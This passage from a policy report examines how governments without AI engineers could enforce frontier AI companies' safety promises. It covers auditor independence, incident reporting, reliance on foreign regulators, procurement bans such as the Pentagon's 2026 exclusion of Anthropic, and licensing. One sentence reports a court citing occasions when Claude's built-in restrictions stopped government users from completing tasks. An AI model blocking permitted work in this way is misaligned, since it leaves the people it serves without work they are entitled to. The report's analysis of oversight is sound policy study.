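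Missing audits were also informative. Each year, roughly 30 percent of plants submitted no audit. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but there were signs that especially dirty plants under the old system were among those that didn't submit. A government that fines companies for bad audits should therefore fine them at least as much for missing ones.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does offer some separate evidence on accuracy-based pay, because reported pollution jumped under the new system when this pay began and stayed roughly flat under the old one. But every auditor in the new system got the incentive at the same time, and something else may have changed then. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could pocket higher pay without reporting accurately if nobody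 checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if plants could choose whom to hire. They also warn that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state, using software that prevents auditors and officials from choosing who audits whom. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed price for the audit.

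### Who hires the AI auditor

Under the September 2026 accord, companies hire their own auditors, as firms did under Gujarat's old system. The accord is weaker in that its auditors report to the company's own board committee, while Gujarat's sent their reports to the regulator. Mascellino reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices, so they will help write the standards and choose the auditors who apply them.

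A government could copy much of the Gujarat reform without employing an engineer. It could collect a levy from the companies, use it to pay auditors at a fixed rate, choose each company's auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, and pay a second firm to repeat part of the work. Officials could manage the money and the random selection themselves, but someone would still have to decide which firms were qualified, and a small state would probably have to borrow another country's list.

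Illinois is the first American state to require large AI developers to retain an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The first audits will take place in 2028, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Fines are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if such a fine were certain, it would not deter a developer that stood to gain $100 million by skipping tests, as in the earlier example.

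California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to develop standards for organisations that verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and lets the state remove them from the register for violations, according to CalMatters' summary. These rules remove some of the more obvious conflicts of interest. In Illinois, though, the developer still hires the auditor, who will want to be rehired the next year.

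Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The audit would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits, but they openly acknowledge what audits can't yet do.

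One proposal sets out four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the second, the proposal's near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more confidential material and takes less on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible today. A regulator can therefore act on a bad finding from a current audit with some confidence, but should be much slower to treat a good one as proof that a company kept its word.

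Brundage and colleagues want to move away from companies paying their own auditors. They mention insurers, industry levies and pools run by a regulator as alternatives, but recommend none because there is so little evidence. They hoped for progress by the end of 2026, which is also the accord's deadline for companies to hire their own auditors.

Paying evaluators centrally would still leave them dependent on developers for access to models. An evaluator may soften a finding about one model to keep access to the next. To remove that pressure, the law would have to guarantee access.

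### Why an AI audit is harder to check

Gujarat's backchecks worked because pollution can be measured as a number. Two technicians with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney a few days apart, and the law sets a limit to compare those readings with. If the readings differ widely and often, somebody is probably lying.

Two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a company tested a model well enough. Paying auditors for accuracy would then lack a firm standard, and might encourage them to guess the second evaluator's conclusion. The model may also have changed since the first evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer retrains the model or alters the software around it.

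The pool of auditors and companies is also far smaller in AI. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked for several hundred plants in the first year. The accord covers six companies, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known evaluators, together had between 35 and 70 staff. A lottery with so few participants doesn't hide much, and the people repeating an audit will often know the people who did it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it surely does here.

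Part of an AI audit can still be repeated. A company could keep a frozen copy of each model it releases and the test files, and a second team could rerun a random sample of the tests. That team could also check the company's list of staff with access to the model weights against its login records. These checks would catch invented or selectively reported results, the main problem in Gujarat. They would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right tests, so any accuracy bonus should depend only on the repeatable part.

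### Insiders, incident reports and complaints

Company staff often know about a breach before anyone else. A whistleblower can supply internal messages and test records that an outside auditor might not think to request, and these may prove the breach without technical analysis. For example, a court needs no technical expertise to understand an email in which a manager agrees to skip a promised test.

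Fear distorts what staff report more than anything else. Those who report their employer may lose their jobs, and those with unsold shares may also lose a great deal of money. Others may exaggerate because they have a grievance, and a regulator without engineers will struggle to tell a serious warning from an ordinary technical disagreement. It can at least ask for documents and give more weight to an allegation that several people make independently. The Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Brundage and colleagues would add rewards for whistleblowers. A low-capacity state can offer less, because most of the staff it needs to hear from live elsewhere, where its laws can't protect their jobs.

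Incident reports give a regulator the company's own dated account of what went wrong, and sometimes an early warning. According to Carahsoft's summary, a developer in Illinois will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning of it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Because the clock starts when the company learns of the incident, a company that monitors its models badly will have fewer incidents to report, and perhaps none. Companies may also describe an incident as minor. Brundage and colleagues point out that bad publicity after honest disclosures gives developers a reason to obscure incidents, which makes the number of reports a poor measure of safety.

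When an AI model breaks into another organisation's systems, that organisation often has its own records, which a regulator can compare with the developer's. If a bank reports an intrusion in March and the developer's logs show that the developer's staff knew about it in January, the regulator can prove late reporting without understanding how the model got in. A state that wants to penalise unreported incidents should therefore give victims somewhere to report them and require developers to keep their logs.

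Public complaints bring in a wider range of experience, from users harmed by bad advice to companies whose data appeared where it shouldn't have. A single complaint proves little, but a regulator can use a cluster of them to decide where to send an auditor. Rivals and campaigners can flood a complaints system, and AI makes it easy to write thousands of plausible letters. Complaints also miss the most serious breaches, because stolen model weights or a skipped biological-weapons test may cause no visible harm until it is too late.

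The same sources can help police the auditors. According to a California Senate analysis, a 2025 version of AB 1405 required the state to keep the reports it received until ten years after an auditor left the register, and to share them with enforcement agencies. Storing reports for that long costs little and would make a pattern of lenient audits easier to spot.

### Borrowing another regulator's judgement

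Medicines regulators in poorer countries often face the same shortage of experts, and many of them base their decisions on the assessment of another regulator they trust, a practice called regulatory reliance. The World Health Organization runs a procedure for this, described in its *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities*. The national authority uses a stronger regulator's assessment instead of repeating the work, but still makes its own decision and so keeps its sovereignty.

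WHO evaluates regulators individually to decide which deserve that trust, and publishes a list of those that pass, the WHO-listed authorities. It previously used the term "stringent regulatory authorities". RAPS, a professional association for people who work in regulation, describes a draft of the policy under which each listing would state the products or functions it covers, the evidence WHO reviewed, and how long it lasts, normally at least five years. South Korea's regulator passed its first assessment in 2023, and WHO later extended its listing to every regulatory function. By August 2025 the list covered 39 agencies, according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional body for the Americas. *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that WHO has since begun a similar scheme for medical devices, with 12 regulators on an interim list.

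Some low- and middle-income countries have roughly halved their approval times through reliance. The WHO procedure for medicines that a stringent authority has already approved began in 2015. In its early years it led to 59 approvals, covering 16 medicines in 23 countries, an average of fewer than three per country. These figures don't show how many approvals would have come anyway, or whether the quality of decisions improved.

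Relying on another country's regulator has weaknesses. Manufacturers change their products after approval, and the relying country may not hear about it. This problem would be much worse for AI than for medicines because developers update AI systems frequently. A mistake by the trusted regulator also spreads to everyone who copied its decision. And a regulator that always relies on another's judgement may never develop the skill to notice when that judgement is wrong or doesn't fit local conditions.

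More fundamentally, a manufacturer applying to sell a medicine has every reason to help one regulator share its findings with another, while an AI company facing a penalty for a broken promise has every reason to prevent this. Reliance should therefore work better where a company needs permission to do something than where a government is trying to prove a breach.

Britain's AI Security Institute probably has the most relevant expertise of the three obvious candidates for other states to rely on. Brundage and colleagues single it out for publishing relatively much, though still a limited amount, about its methods and findings. Its tests show what a model can do, but seldom whether the developer broke a promise. Another state could compare the institute's findings with the developer's promises. If the institute found that a model gave real help with biological weapons, and the developer had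 promised not to release such a model without certain safeguards, only the safeguards would remain in dispute. But developers give outside evaluators access voluntarily, so if the institute reports nothing, it may have found no problem or may never have had access to the model.

The EU AI Office is closer to a listed medicines authority, because its work can lead to a formal decision by the European Commission, which would be the easiest finding for another government to use. A law could say that when the Commission fines a developer over a specified safety duty, the developer must answer locally for the same conduct or face a penalty. A clerk could check whether that condition was met by reading the decision. However, a company may appeal for years, and breaking a European rule doesn't necessarily mean it broke a promise made to the world.

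For other governments, California is more useful as a source of evidence than of rulings. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that under the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the claims. Any country can read what companies publish under that law and compare it with how those companies behave locally. Incident reports are harder to use because they go to Californian officials, and another government would need an agreement to see them. *Trust but Verify* predicts that many governments will want these reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

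No organisation yet does for AI regulators what WHO does for medicines regulators. The closest is an international network of government AI institutes, formed in 2024, whose members have included Kenya, Britain, the United States and the European Commission. In July 2025, Kenya and eight other members, including Britain and the Commission, took part in a joint exercise to test AI agents. Such exercises could teach a small regulator which foreign findings to trust, a skill it would need even if it never tested a model alone.

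## Excluding a company from public purchasing

Excluding a company from public purchasing is much easier than collecting a fine, because the state only has to stop buying from the company rather than take money from it. Even a lab with no office or assets in a country can lose its government contracts there. The penalty does not affect a lab that sells nothing to the government.

An exclusion scheme has five stages. An eligibility rule sets out what a seller must do or hold. Someone finds that a company doesn't meet the rule, and an official removes it from the list of permitted sellers. The company can appeal. It returns to the list when a fixed period ends or when it meets a condition, such as passing a new inspection.

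Determining whether a company broke a safety promise is the stage that takes expertise, and the wording of the eligibility rule decides who must supply it. If the rule bars companies that have cheated on safety tests, officials have to prove the cheating. If it admits only companies with a valid safety certificate, the company has to obtain one, and a clerk can check whether it has expired. The certifier still needs experts, but one certifier can serve many governments that have none.

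Governments can also rely on other institutions' findings of misconduct. When a firm commits fraud or corruption on a project the World Bank finances, the Bank usually bars it for at least three years and until it shows that it has improved its controls. Since 2010 the Bank and four regional development banks have generally honoured one another's longer bans. A ministry that is unable to investigate a multinational itself can check whether the company is on the Bank's public list of barred firms.

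### Medicines that donors refuse to buy

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run the best-known scheme of this kind, its prequalification programme, since 2001. The programme began with medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, many of them generics bought for countries whose regulators could not assess them. A manufacturer applies voluntarily and submits evidence of the product's quality, safety and efficacy. For a generic, this usually includes a bioequivalence study, which tests whether the body absorbs the copy much as it absorbs the original. WHO reviews the evidence, inspects the factory and may inspect the laboratory that ran the study. It lists products that pass and can later suspend or remove them.

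WHO cannot fine a manufacturer, but its list of prequalified products matters because donors use it to decide which medicines to fund. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria lets countries spend its grants on medicines for these diseases only if WHO has prequalified the product or a trusted regulator has approved it. There is a temporary exception for products that an expert panel has reviewed. A manufacturer that loses its listing and has no other approval loses access to much of the market.

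In May 2004 WHO removed two HIV medicines made by the Indian company Cipla from its list after inspectors found problems at the outside laboratory that had run the bioequivalence studies. Cipla commissioned new studies, and WHO restored both medicines that November. Ranbaxy, another Indian company, lost three listings in August for similar reasons and later chose to withdraw its remaining HIV medicines. Cipla knew what it had to do to be relisted and could do it within months. A clear, achievable way to return probably matters as much as the size of the lost sales, because a company that can't return has little reason to improve.

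In a survey of malaria medicines on sale in six African countries, which WHO published in 2011, about 28 percent of fully tested samples failed to meet quality standards, compared with fewer than 4 percent of prequalified products. It is unclear how much of this gap the programme caused, since careful manufacturers are more likely to apply. Either way, the certificate was a good guide to quality for a buyer with no laboratory.

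A purchasing rule for AI would have to give each certificate a short life and tie it to a named version of the model.

### Debarred firms in Brazil

Exclusion can seriously damage a company that depends on public contracts. In *The Employee Costs of Corporate Debarment*, Christiane Szerman (2023) linked Brazilian records of firms barred from public contracts to employment records for firms and individual workers. She compared debarred firms, before and after the penalty, with similar firms that remained eligible. After debarment, firms employed fewer people and were more likely to disappear from the formal economy, and their workers' yearly earnings fell.

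The penalty took effect, which is encouraging for a low-capacity state. Brazil publishes its list of barred suppliers, so a purchasing officer anywhere in the country can apply another agency's decision. But much of the harm fell on employees who may have had nothing to do with the misconduct. Szerman's study also measures what happened to firms that authorities had already punished, and it doesn't establish how many others behaved better out of fear.

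A frontier lab is also very different from a builder or caterer that depends on government work. Most labs have large private businesses, and their engineers would find new jobs quickly. The Brazilian results are therefore better evidence that governments can exclude a company than that exclusion would hurt a lab much.

### The Amazon soy moratorium

Private buyers can also exclude sellers. In July 2006, after a Greenpeace campaign linked Amazon soy to European food companies, the main soy traders in Brazil agreed not to buy soy from Amazon land cleared after that date. They later moved the cut-off to July 2008. These traders bought about 90 percent of the region's soy, so a farmer they rejected had few other customers. Satellite images showed which farms had planted soy on newly cleared land, so identifying them didn't depend on local inspectors or the farmers' honesty.

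Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015), in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, found that nearly 30 percent of soy expansion in the Brazilian Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the share was about 1 percent. Brazil was also enforcing its forest laws more strictly in those years, so the moratorium can't explain the whole decline. In *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) tried to isolate the moratorium's effect by comparing land suited to soy with land that was not, in the Amazon and in the neighbouring savannah, before and after 2006. They estimated that the moratorium prevented about 18,000 square kilometres of deforestation over ten years, give or take 9,000.

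The agreement has since broken down for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. In August 2025, investigators at Brazil's competition authority ordered the traders to suspend it, arguing that they were acting as a buyers' cartel. The order was then contested in court. Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, had also passed a law withdrawing tax benefits from companies whose purchasing conditions went beyond the country's environmental law. In January 2026, when that law was due to take effect, the traders' main association announced it was leaving the agreement.

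Banks or hospitals that agreed to stop buying from a lab after a broken safety promise could face the same complaint about competition. A government that wants private buyers to join an exclusion should probably give them legal protection in advance. The traders also left once staying in began to cost them money, and members of any voluntary boycott can do the same.

### Suppliers that a government cannot replace

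Barring a supplier also hurts the buyer. Emmanuelle Auriol and Tina Søreide's *An Economic Analysis of Debarment* (2017) treats exclusion as a change to the market as well as a punishment. Each exclusion leaves fewer bidders for the next contract, so the remaining firms can charge more or collude more easily. A government with twenty road builders will hardly notice the loss of one, but if it has only two, barring one gives the other a monopoly.

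Suppose that excluding a supplier would save a government 20 by preventing later breaches, but switching to the only rival would cost 30. The government will keep buying from the supplier, and a supplier that can work this out will ignore the threat of exclusion. In 2008, Siemens paid American authorities about $800 million to settle charges arising from worldwide bribery, and the US Defense Logistics Agency still judged it fit to hold federal contracts.

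Governments are least likely to exclude the companies whose broken promises would matter most, because those companies are hard to replace. Frontier AI has few suppliers, and each tends to be better than the others at something. Switching also takes time, because a ministry that has built its tax or hospital software around one model has to test and adjust everything again.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

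In 2026 the United States government excluded Anthropic, a frontier lab, from public purchasing for keeping a safety restriction. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

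Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones, but they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not technically enforce them on military systems or see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

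At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours of the talks failing, OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon. *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed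 to accept the wording Anthropic had rejected, while maintaining that other safeguards would impose the same restrictions in practice.

The formal paperwork, issued in early March, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It barred Anthropic from supplying anything bought for national security systems, directly or through a contractor. A separate memorandum required the department to remove the company's products within 180 days.

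The President and Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion on 27 February, but the four-page memorandum justifying it is dated 2 March, which reverses the usual order. The exclusion had no end date and no conditions for return. Anthropic could ask the department to reconsider, but Hegseth rejected its request in June.

The Pentagon has far more technical staff than a low-capacity state, yet its lawyers argued that it could not fully evaluate the product. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that at a July hearing they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not assess them as it would hardware. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at a May hearing in the other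 court.

If opacity alone justifies an exclusion, officials can exclude any lab they like, because every frontier model is opaque. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The memorandum had also suggested that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Lin found it undisputed that the company cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the department and its cloud providers test each new version before use.

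### What the ban cost Anthropic

Anthropic's executives estimated the damage in March court filings, which Reuters summarised in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Most of their largest figures were forecasts.

| Item | Amount | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for 2026 across the whole business | Multiple billions of dollars | Forecast |
| Revenue for 2026 from Pentagon work alone | Hundreds of millions | Forecast |
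| Yearly revenue from current and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million | Expected immediately |
| Future sales linked to a partner's work for the Food and Drug Administration | More than $100 million | Forecast, after the partner had switched to a rival model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
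| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million, reduced to $5 million | Cut |

The losses to date were much smaller than the forecasts. One partner had switched models for a government project, one contract was on hold, and one customer had halved its spending. The Pentagon also cancelled its own contracts with the company, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

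Lin's temporary order of 26 March then limited the damage. By September Anthropic was saying that the label had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, Reuters reported in *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). As a litigant, the company had reason to give a high figure.

Most of the forecast loss was in sales to contractors and private customers, with only a small part in direct sales to the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers wrote to Anthropic about the risk of being associated with it, and the financial technology company that halved its contract blamed the dispute. Hegseth's post probably contributed, because in it he told contractors to cut ties that the law allowed them to keep.

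Anthropic faced a clear threat and a deadline and had a simple way to comply, but it refused to give up the two restrictions, saying that removing them would contradict its founding purpose. It may also have expected to win in court. After 27 February the ban gave the company even less reason to change its terms, since a penalty cannot influence a company that will suffer it either way. Lin concluded from the government's own filings that accepting the clause that day would not have prevented the ban, because the Pentagon said it would still have feared secret changes to the model.

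### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and a different court reviews each.

Congress passed the older law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must consult purchasing officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. In California, Anthropic challenged both this designation and the orders of 27 February.

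The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress assigned cases under it to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The law refers to the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and it does not mention an adversary. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observes that the government rarely uses this law and could have wound down its relationship with the company through ordinary purchasing channels.

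On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a hearing before the penalty. She also held that the company didn't fit the 2010 definition and that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Nothing in the record showed which less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered. Her ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier.

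The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the company's good intentions were irrelevant. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic cannot alter an installed model, it shapes each new version through training, and the military will need new versions. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the court cited several occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks.

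Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it requires deception. A supplier that openly states its terms and sticks to them does not deceive anyone. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the label.

The rulings are compatible on the statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. They conflict over why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for public criticism, while the majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had to hear the company before acting. Lin saw no urgency that could excuse skipping that step, but the majority thought the need for speed justified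 a hearing afterwards.

The documents support Lin's account of the motive better than the majority's, because the memorandum lists the company's hostility "through the press" among its reasons. But the company's refusal also mattered, and the Pentagon began its threats only after the company had refused for months.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's own exclusion remains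 in force while the request is pending.

Anthropic has meanwhile served much of the penalty. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause its designation as a supply-chain risk, although the court accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against military needs during a war. Because an exclusion takes effect immediately and an appeal takes months, a wrongful exclusion can do most of its damage before a court decides whether it was lawful.

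### When exclusion could enforce a safety promise

A ban deters a company only if the buyer is large. The company in the earlier example gains $100 million by skipping its safety tests. If a small country buys $10 million of its services a year, and the company makes a 30 percent profit on those sales, a three-year ban costs it $9 million. Twelve such countries would have to ban the company together before its loss exceeded its gain, even if they were certain to catch it. The Global Fund solved this problem for medicines by attaching one rule to money spent in many countries. Development banks and donors that pay for government software could do the same for AI.

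The availability of substitutes matters just as much. The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were available, but the removal missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems, according to 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). Palantir's technology chief has since said that the change did not disrupt operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), though Palantir is a military contractor and unlikely to say otherwise.

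Other parts of the government were less willing to do without the company. In April, while the ban was before the courts, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. In September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the ban after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). A government can reduce this dependence before a dispute by keeping a second supplier under contract and requiring software that can switch between models.

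Exclusion is far more powerful when it also drives away private customers, and more dangerous when the finding is wrong. A small state could get some of this effect by publishing its reasons so that banks and insurers can judge them. It should not order private companies to join in, as Hegseth did.

Protection against political use is the hardest condition to meet. Exclusion appeals to a weak regulator because it needs no technical finding, but that also leaves a court with little to check. Several features of the medicines scheme would help. Separate bodies certify and buy the products, the criteria are set before any dispute, and the manufacturer knows how to get back on the list. A purchasing law could also require a hearing before exclusion and set a maximum term. It could forbid officials to exclude a company for a safety limit that it disclosed before signing, but still let them buy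 from another company.

Current American purchasing rules for AI do not make a lab's safety commitments a condition of sale. Hegseth's January instruction requires sellers to accept any lawful use, which penalises a company for promising more restraint than the law demands. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to buy only language models that meet its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

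The July order contains a clause worth copying. If a vendor breaches the standards and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing its model. A government could apply the same clause to documentation requirements, such as holding a current audit certificate or reporting incidents on time. The company would then bear part of the cost of switching, the cost that most often leads governments to overlook breaches.

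## Licence conditions and the power to block a service

A purchasing ban costs a company only its sales to the government. Losing a required licence also costs it private sales, because the company may no longer operate in the country.

A government can make a voluntary commitment binding by writing it into a company's licence, though this does not make a vague promise any more specific. For example, the signatories of the White House accord promised to hire outside auditors. A licence could require each company to have a contract with an auditor from an approved list and to file the audit report by 31 March every year. A company that failed to file the report on time would be in breach of its licence, even if no one was harmed.

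Licensing laws usually let the regulator escalate, starting with a written warning and a deadline. If the company misses the deadline, the regulator suspends part of the permission, perhaps by stopping the company from signing up new customers or by making it switch off one feature. The next steps are full suspension, with terms for lifting it, and then withdrawal, after which the company has to apply again. Partial suspension is probably the most useful step, because closing a large service also hurts everyone who relies on it. If the regulator can only warn or close, a company with millions of users knows the regulator will hesitate to close it.

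### Licensing a company, a model or a service

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) reviews several proposals for licensing AI. The proposals differ in what would need permission, which largely determines how much expertise the regulator needs.

| Licence for | What the regulator has to judge | Feasible without AI engineers? |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Whether it has the required audits, procedures, staff and incident reports | Yes, if the conditions are documentary |
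| A model | Whether one system is safe enough to release, or even to train | Only by relying on someone else's assessment |
| A service | What a chatbot or app does to people in the country | Yes, for harms that anyone can see |

In 2023 the American senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a licence for dominant technology platforms. Senior executives would have had to certify every year that their company was complying. Such a requirement would suit a regulator without engineers, and the penalty for a false certificate could fall on the executive who signed it instead of only on shareholders.

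Researchers at OpenAI favoured a model licence, which they compared to new drug approval. A developer would have to show that a frontier model met safety standards before deploying it widely. They also considered requiring a licence to develop such models, because someone could steal one before its release. Another Senate proposal, from Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, combined the two approaches. Companies would register their most capable models, test them, report incidents and accept audits by a new oversight body.

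Congress passed none of these proposals, and American policy has since moved away from licensing. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with federal evaluators, and expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing (Koonin, 2026). China comes closest to licensing services, since it requires public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch.

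### Whether a weak regulator could run a licensing scheme

Guha and colleagues doubt that even the United States could license AI well. A test before release works best when it imitates how people will use the product, as a car crash test imitates common accidents. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the tester doesn't know which uses to imitate. Developers also keep updating their models, and the regulator would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI medical devices by August 2024 and has started approving some planned updates in advance, but each of those devices does a fairly narrow job. In 2018, the FDA typically took about ten months to review a standard new drug, and a frontier lab may release several models in that time.

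More and more systems would also cross any fixed threshold of capability, because developers can build small models that match older large ones at little cost. Developers abroad could ignore the scheme. The expense of getting a licence would be hardest for small companies to bear, which may be one reason large ones have supported the idea. A threshold based on users or sales would have missed OpenAI just before it released ChatGPT.

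Most of these objections apply to a regulator that has to decide whether a model is safe, and are much weaker against a company licence whose conditions can be checked from documents. For example, updating a model doesn't change whether its developer has hired an auditor. A government that wants to enforce existing promises also doesn't need a technical definition of a frontier model, because it already knows which companies made the promises. It could require licences only from those companies with many users in the country, which would spare small developers.

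Two measures that Guha and colleagues recommend, incident reporting and outside audits, would make good licence conditions. They think incident reporting needs little technical or institutional capacity, and that outside audits could verify companies' claims without a drastic increase in government expertise. They propose these measures as better uses of effort than a licensing agency, but a licence is one way to make both compulsory.

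This answer doesn't work for the model licence. A low-capacity state would have to rely on another regulator's decision that a model was safe, and neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor the EU AI Office issues approvals it could copy. The answer also does nothing about developers who operate from abroad without a licence.

### Fines and sales bans in telecoms

Phone companies need a licence almost everywhere, so weak regulators have long enforced licence conditions against large firms, some of them foreign. The best-known case in Africa involves MTN, a South African company that is Nigeria's largest mobile operator.

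In August 2015 the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC) gave operators seven days to cut off SIM cards that lacked proper registration. The government regarded these cards as a security threat, and kidnappers had recently used MTN cards with no registration data when they seized a former finance minister. According to the commission's account in ITWeb Africa's *NCC suspends all regulatory services for MTN Nigeria* (2015), MTN was the only operator that did not comply.

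MTN had already paid a small fine for this kind of breach. The Nigerian Communications Commission's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Report* (2015) for the third quarter records a fine of 80.4 million naira for 402 cards, or 200,000 naira each. On 20 October the commission applied the same rate to more than five million cards, for a fine of 1.04 trillion naira, about $5.2 billion. That was at least twice MTN Nigeria's average annual profit, according to Fox News (2015). The commission only had to count the cards still working after the deadline, not judge how well MTN ran its network.

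MTN admitted the breach and pleaded for leniency, according to Engineering News' *Nigerian commission stands by MTN fine, the company's 2nd*. Its shares fell 14 percent on the day the news broke, and its chief executive resigned two weeks later. A Nigerian newspaper, citing a document it had obtained, reported that the commission had suspended all regulatory services to MTN until it paid the fine. If so, MTN would have had to wait for any new approvals, but its existing customers could still make calls.

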